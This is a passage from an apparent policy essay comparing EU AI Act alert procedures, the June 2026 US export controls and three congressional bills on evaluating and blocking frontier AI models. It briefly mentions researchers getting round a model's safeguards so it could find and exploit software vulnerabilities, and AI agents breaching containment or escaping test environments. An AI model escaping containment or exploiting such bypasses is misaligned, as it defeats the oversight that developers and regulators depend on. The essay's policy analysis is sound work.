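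The Commission can do more than request documents and test the model. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. An alert about Larch could therefore end with Larch leaving the European market. But under Article 90, the Commission decides whether to take each step after the alert, and it has no deadline for deciding. Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. It could then ask an expert who had voted for the alert to test whether the alert was right, so it would be wise to choose somebody else.

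By late November 2026 the Commission had announced no qualified alert. The panel could have sent one without the public knowing, because members sign confidentiality declarations and send alerts through a secure channel, but more likely it hadn't needed to. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say how often models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

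The advice was private, but the AI Office could turn it into a legal demand. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, had said earlier in the year that answering such requests would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Within about six weeks of the October meeting, the experts' questions had reached two of the most important developers, without a vote of 31 members. The Commission has not published the answers, so it is too early to know whether they will change anything.

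The title of the Agence Europe article also points to a staffing limit. Forty people working on AI safety is a respectable number for a regulator, but UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does not have to enforce anything. A panel of 60 can help with the science but cannot supply the full-time investigators the AI Office would need if several alerts arrived in the same month.

The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a secondary rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This may prove more useful than the alert. If evaluators kept finding dangerous abilities in models just below the threshold, the Commission could lower it to cover them all at once, without waiting for a vote on each.

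### The American restrictions of June 2026

The American export controls of 12 June 2026 involved far less procedure. They led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 down for everyone days after unveiling them, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Anthropic said the government's concern began with a report from cybersecurity researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them.

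The Commerce Department formally imposed the controls, but CAISI's own tests apparently had little effect on the decision. According to Transformer, the advisers and business leaders who shaped it included Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence, though CAISI is part of his department. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A few weeks after the ban, Fable 5 became widely available again, and Mythos 5 returned for a group of government-approved American organisations.

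That same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials overruled their experts. CAISI may have found exactly what Amazon found, and the advisers may have agreed with both. Outsiders also cannot check whether the danger justified the ban or had passed when the ban ended.

The episode also complicates the ranking of links by strength. Amazon's report had no legal status, yet it led to the withdrawal of a leading model within days, which a European alert could hardly have matched. A finding can lead to action very quickly if it reaches the right people at the right moment, but this depends on who has the president's attention that week, which a testing institute cannot plan for.

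The export controls the government used were also poorly suited to the problem. They restrict who may use a product, but an American could have exploited the flaw in the model's safeguards as easily as a foreigner. A better power would have let the department suspend the model until Anthropic had fixed the flaw and a tester had confirmed the fix.

The US government has since relied heavily on requests. Trump signed an order for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but developers take part voluntarily. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers because the administration asked it to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

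### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals to give such decisions a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who tests the models and what must happen before the government can intervene.

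| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| What triggers a decision | Evidence that a model is dangerous | A developer's wish to release an advanced model | A planned release or internal use, or an emergency |
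| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, with CAISI setting some conditions |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval before release | Yes |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan introduced with Jay Obernolte, would require the largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the government. This would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier could see unredacted records and interview staff. It would report at least every six months to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. Trahan's later revision no longer stops states from passing stronger laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

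If a verifier decided that Larch posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend Larch with a provisional order lasting 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew the final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

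The threshold is high, however. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. To be imminent, it must be "present or impending". A 20-point rise in amateurs' success at one laboratory task would not clearly qualify, even though many people would want the developer to respond. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and welcomed the bill, wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before catastrophe was imminent.

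The July text gives verifiers better incentives. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had checked turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. A verifier would therefore gain nothing by keeping quiet to please its client. But it might list every fault it could imagine, leaving the regulator to work out which warnings were serious.

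Two other provisions look weak. The regulator could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. As training methods become more efficient, a model as dangerous as today's best may soon need less computing power than that, and the regulator could not cover it. The European Commission does not have this problem. The regulator would be a new under secretary of commerce, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this position in a single line among its definitions. That is a weak basis for an official who would license every verifier in the country, given how quickly the White House removed a director of CAISI.

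In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" working within AI companies. He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Nobody would need to raise an alarm, because the evaluators' findings would always go to somebody who had to make a decision. The American cities were most likely to use their own evidence in this situation. The drawback is that harmless models would also have to wait for approval, and a regulator with too few staff would soon have a backlog.

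Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models against government standards before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could require a developer to keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect allow CAISI to forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to other people. The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties for violations and emergency powers for "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

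The draft's main weakness is timing. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other provisions would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the relevant abilities doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold before the first routine evaluation. Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI is small and would have to write the standards and hire the evaluators. Congress could shorten the wait by paying for the hiring before the duties begin.

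Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would leave the decision to a judge. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend a model. A judge would be harder to lobby than a president's advisers, but the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. It is doubtful whether Amazon's discovery in June would have met that standard. Anthropic has an interest in making bans difficult because the June ban hit it, though it may be right that the ban was badly done.

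None of these proposals is close to becoming law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the July FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing by mid-September, and Obernolte then hoped for one in November. The sponsors will need to reintroduce their bills in the Congress that meets in January, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) found that Democrats were eager to act on AI but that it was still unclear what form this would take. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican support among its sponsors, from a single member.

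### Joining or separating evaluator and regulator

The bills also differ on whether a model's testers should work for its regulator. They largely would under the SAFE AI Act, while the other two bills would have private verifiers do the testing and leave the decisions to the government.

The best argument for combining testing and regulation is CAISI's experience in June, when it tested the right model at about the right time but no official or company was legally obliged to heed the results. A regulator that runs its own tests can't ignore the results so easily, doesn't have to spend weeks finding out what another office's results mean, and can design a test around the decision it has to make. Governments already regulate medicines this way. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration examine a company's trial data, and the same agency decides whether the company may sell the drug.

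Drug companies give this regulator a great deal of data because they can't sell their drugs otherwise. This weakens the usual argument for separation, which is that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. If Congress required approval before release, AI developers would have the same reason to share, at least for the information on the regulator's list.

The argument is stronger for information that no regulator would think to ask for. American aviation offers a good precedent. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and others to report safety problems, but people were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead, and it still does. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. The FAA can use them to change its rules,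 but it does not use a report to punish the person who sent it, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

NASA's barrier is more sensible than the one in H.R. 9363, which would keep regulators from using what a company had told CAISI, because NASA's lets the regulator learn about the hazard. Copying it for AI would be difficult because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If CAISI passed on an anonymous report that an agent had escaped from a test environment at a large Californian company, most people in the field could quickly guess which company it was. Since anonymity would be impossible, companies would instead have to be promised that the regulator would not fine them for what they volunteered.

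Evaluators and regulators should also be separate because they answer different questions. The imagined study of Larch found a difference of 20 percentage points, but with only 40 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38. An evaluator should report the whole range. A regulator has to decide whether a danger that might be trivial or grave justifies keeping a useful product off the market, and statistics can't settle that. If one office does both jobs, its staff will be tempted to overstate how clearly the evidence supports their decision.

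The July FRONTIER Act does not fully separate estimating risk from deciding whether to accept it, even though its verifiers are separate from the government. They would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would then decide, for example, how much medical research justifies a small chance of a mass killing. Elected officials, or people who answer to them, ought to make that judgement, and the verifier should give them an estimate of the risk.

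A body with both jobs may also defend its own past decisions. If a joint regulator approved Larch in March, its testers would find it awkward to announce in June that Larch was dangerous. Congress had a similar worry about transport, so in 1974 it voted to take the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department, whose agencies the board often had reason to criticise. The board still cannot issue orders, but by its own count more than 80 per cent of its recommendations have led to changes. AI evaluators should not expect to do as well, because a plane crash is public and airlines have strong reasons to prevent the next one, whereas a developer can dispute whether an escaped agent did any harm.

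The practical objection to separation is that there are too few experts. If the United States can hire only 50 good testers, splitting them evenly between an institute and a regulator would leave each with too few to build something like Zero Energy. A government can avoid this by keeping the testers in one team and having someone outside it make the regulatory decisions. The SAFE AI Act does this for its most drastic power, since the commerce secretary would decide whether to block a release. But CAISI itself would impose the limits on growing capabilities.

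Separate evaluation bodies also need a firmer link to regulators than either the EU or the FRONTIER Act provides. A European alert does not oblige the Commission to take any particular action. The July FRONTIER Act gives a verifier 72 hours to warn the commerce secretary, but its official summary mentions no deadline for the secretary to respond. Legislators could require the regulator to decide on an alert or referral within, say, ten working days and to give written reasons, which it must publish unless they would help an attacker. The evaluators would have no power over the developer, and the regulator could still decide that they were wrong.
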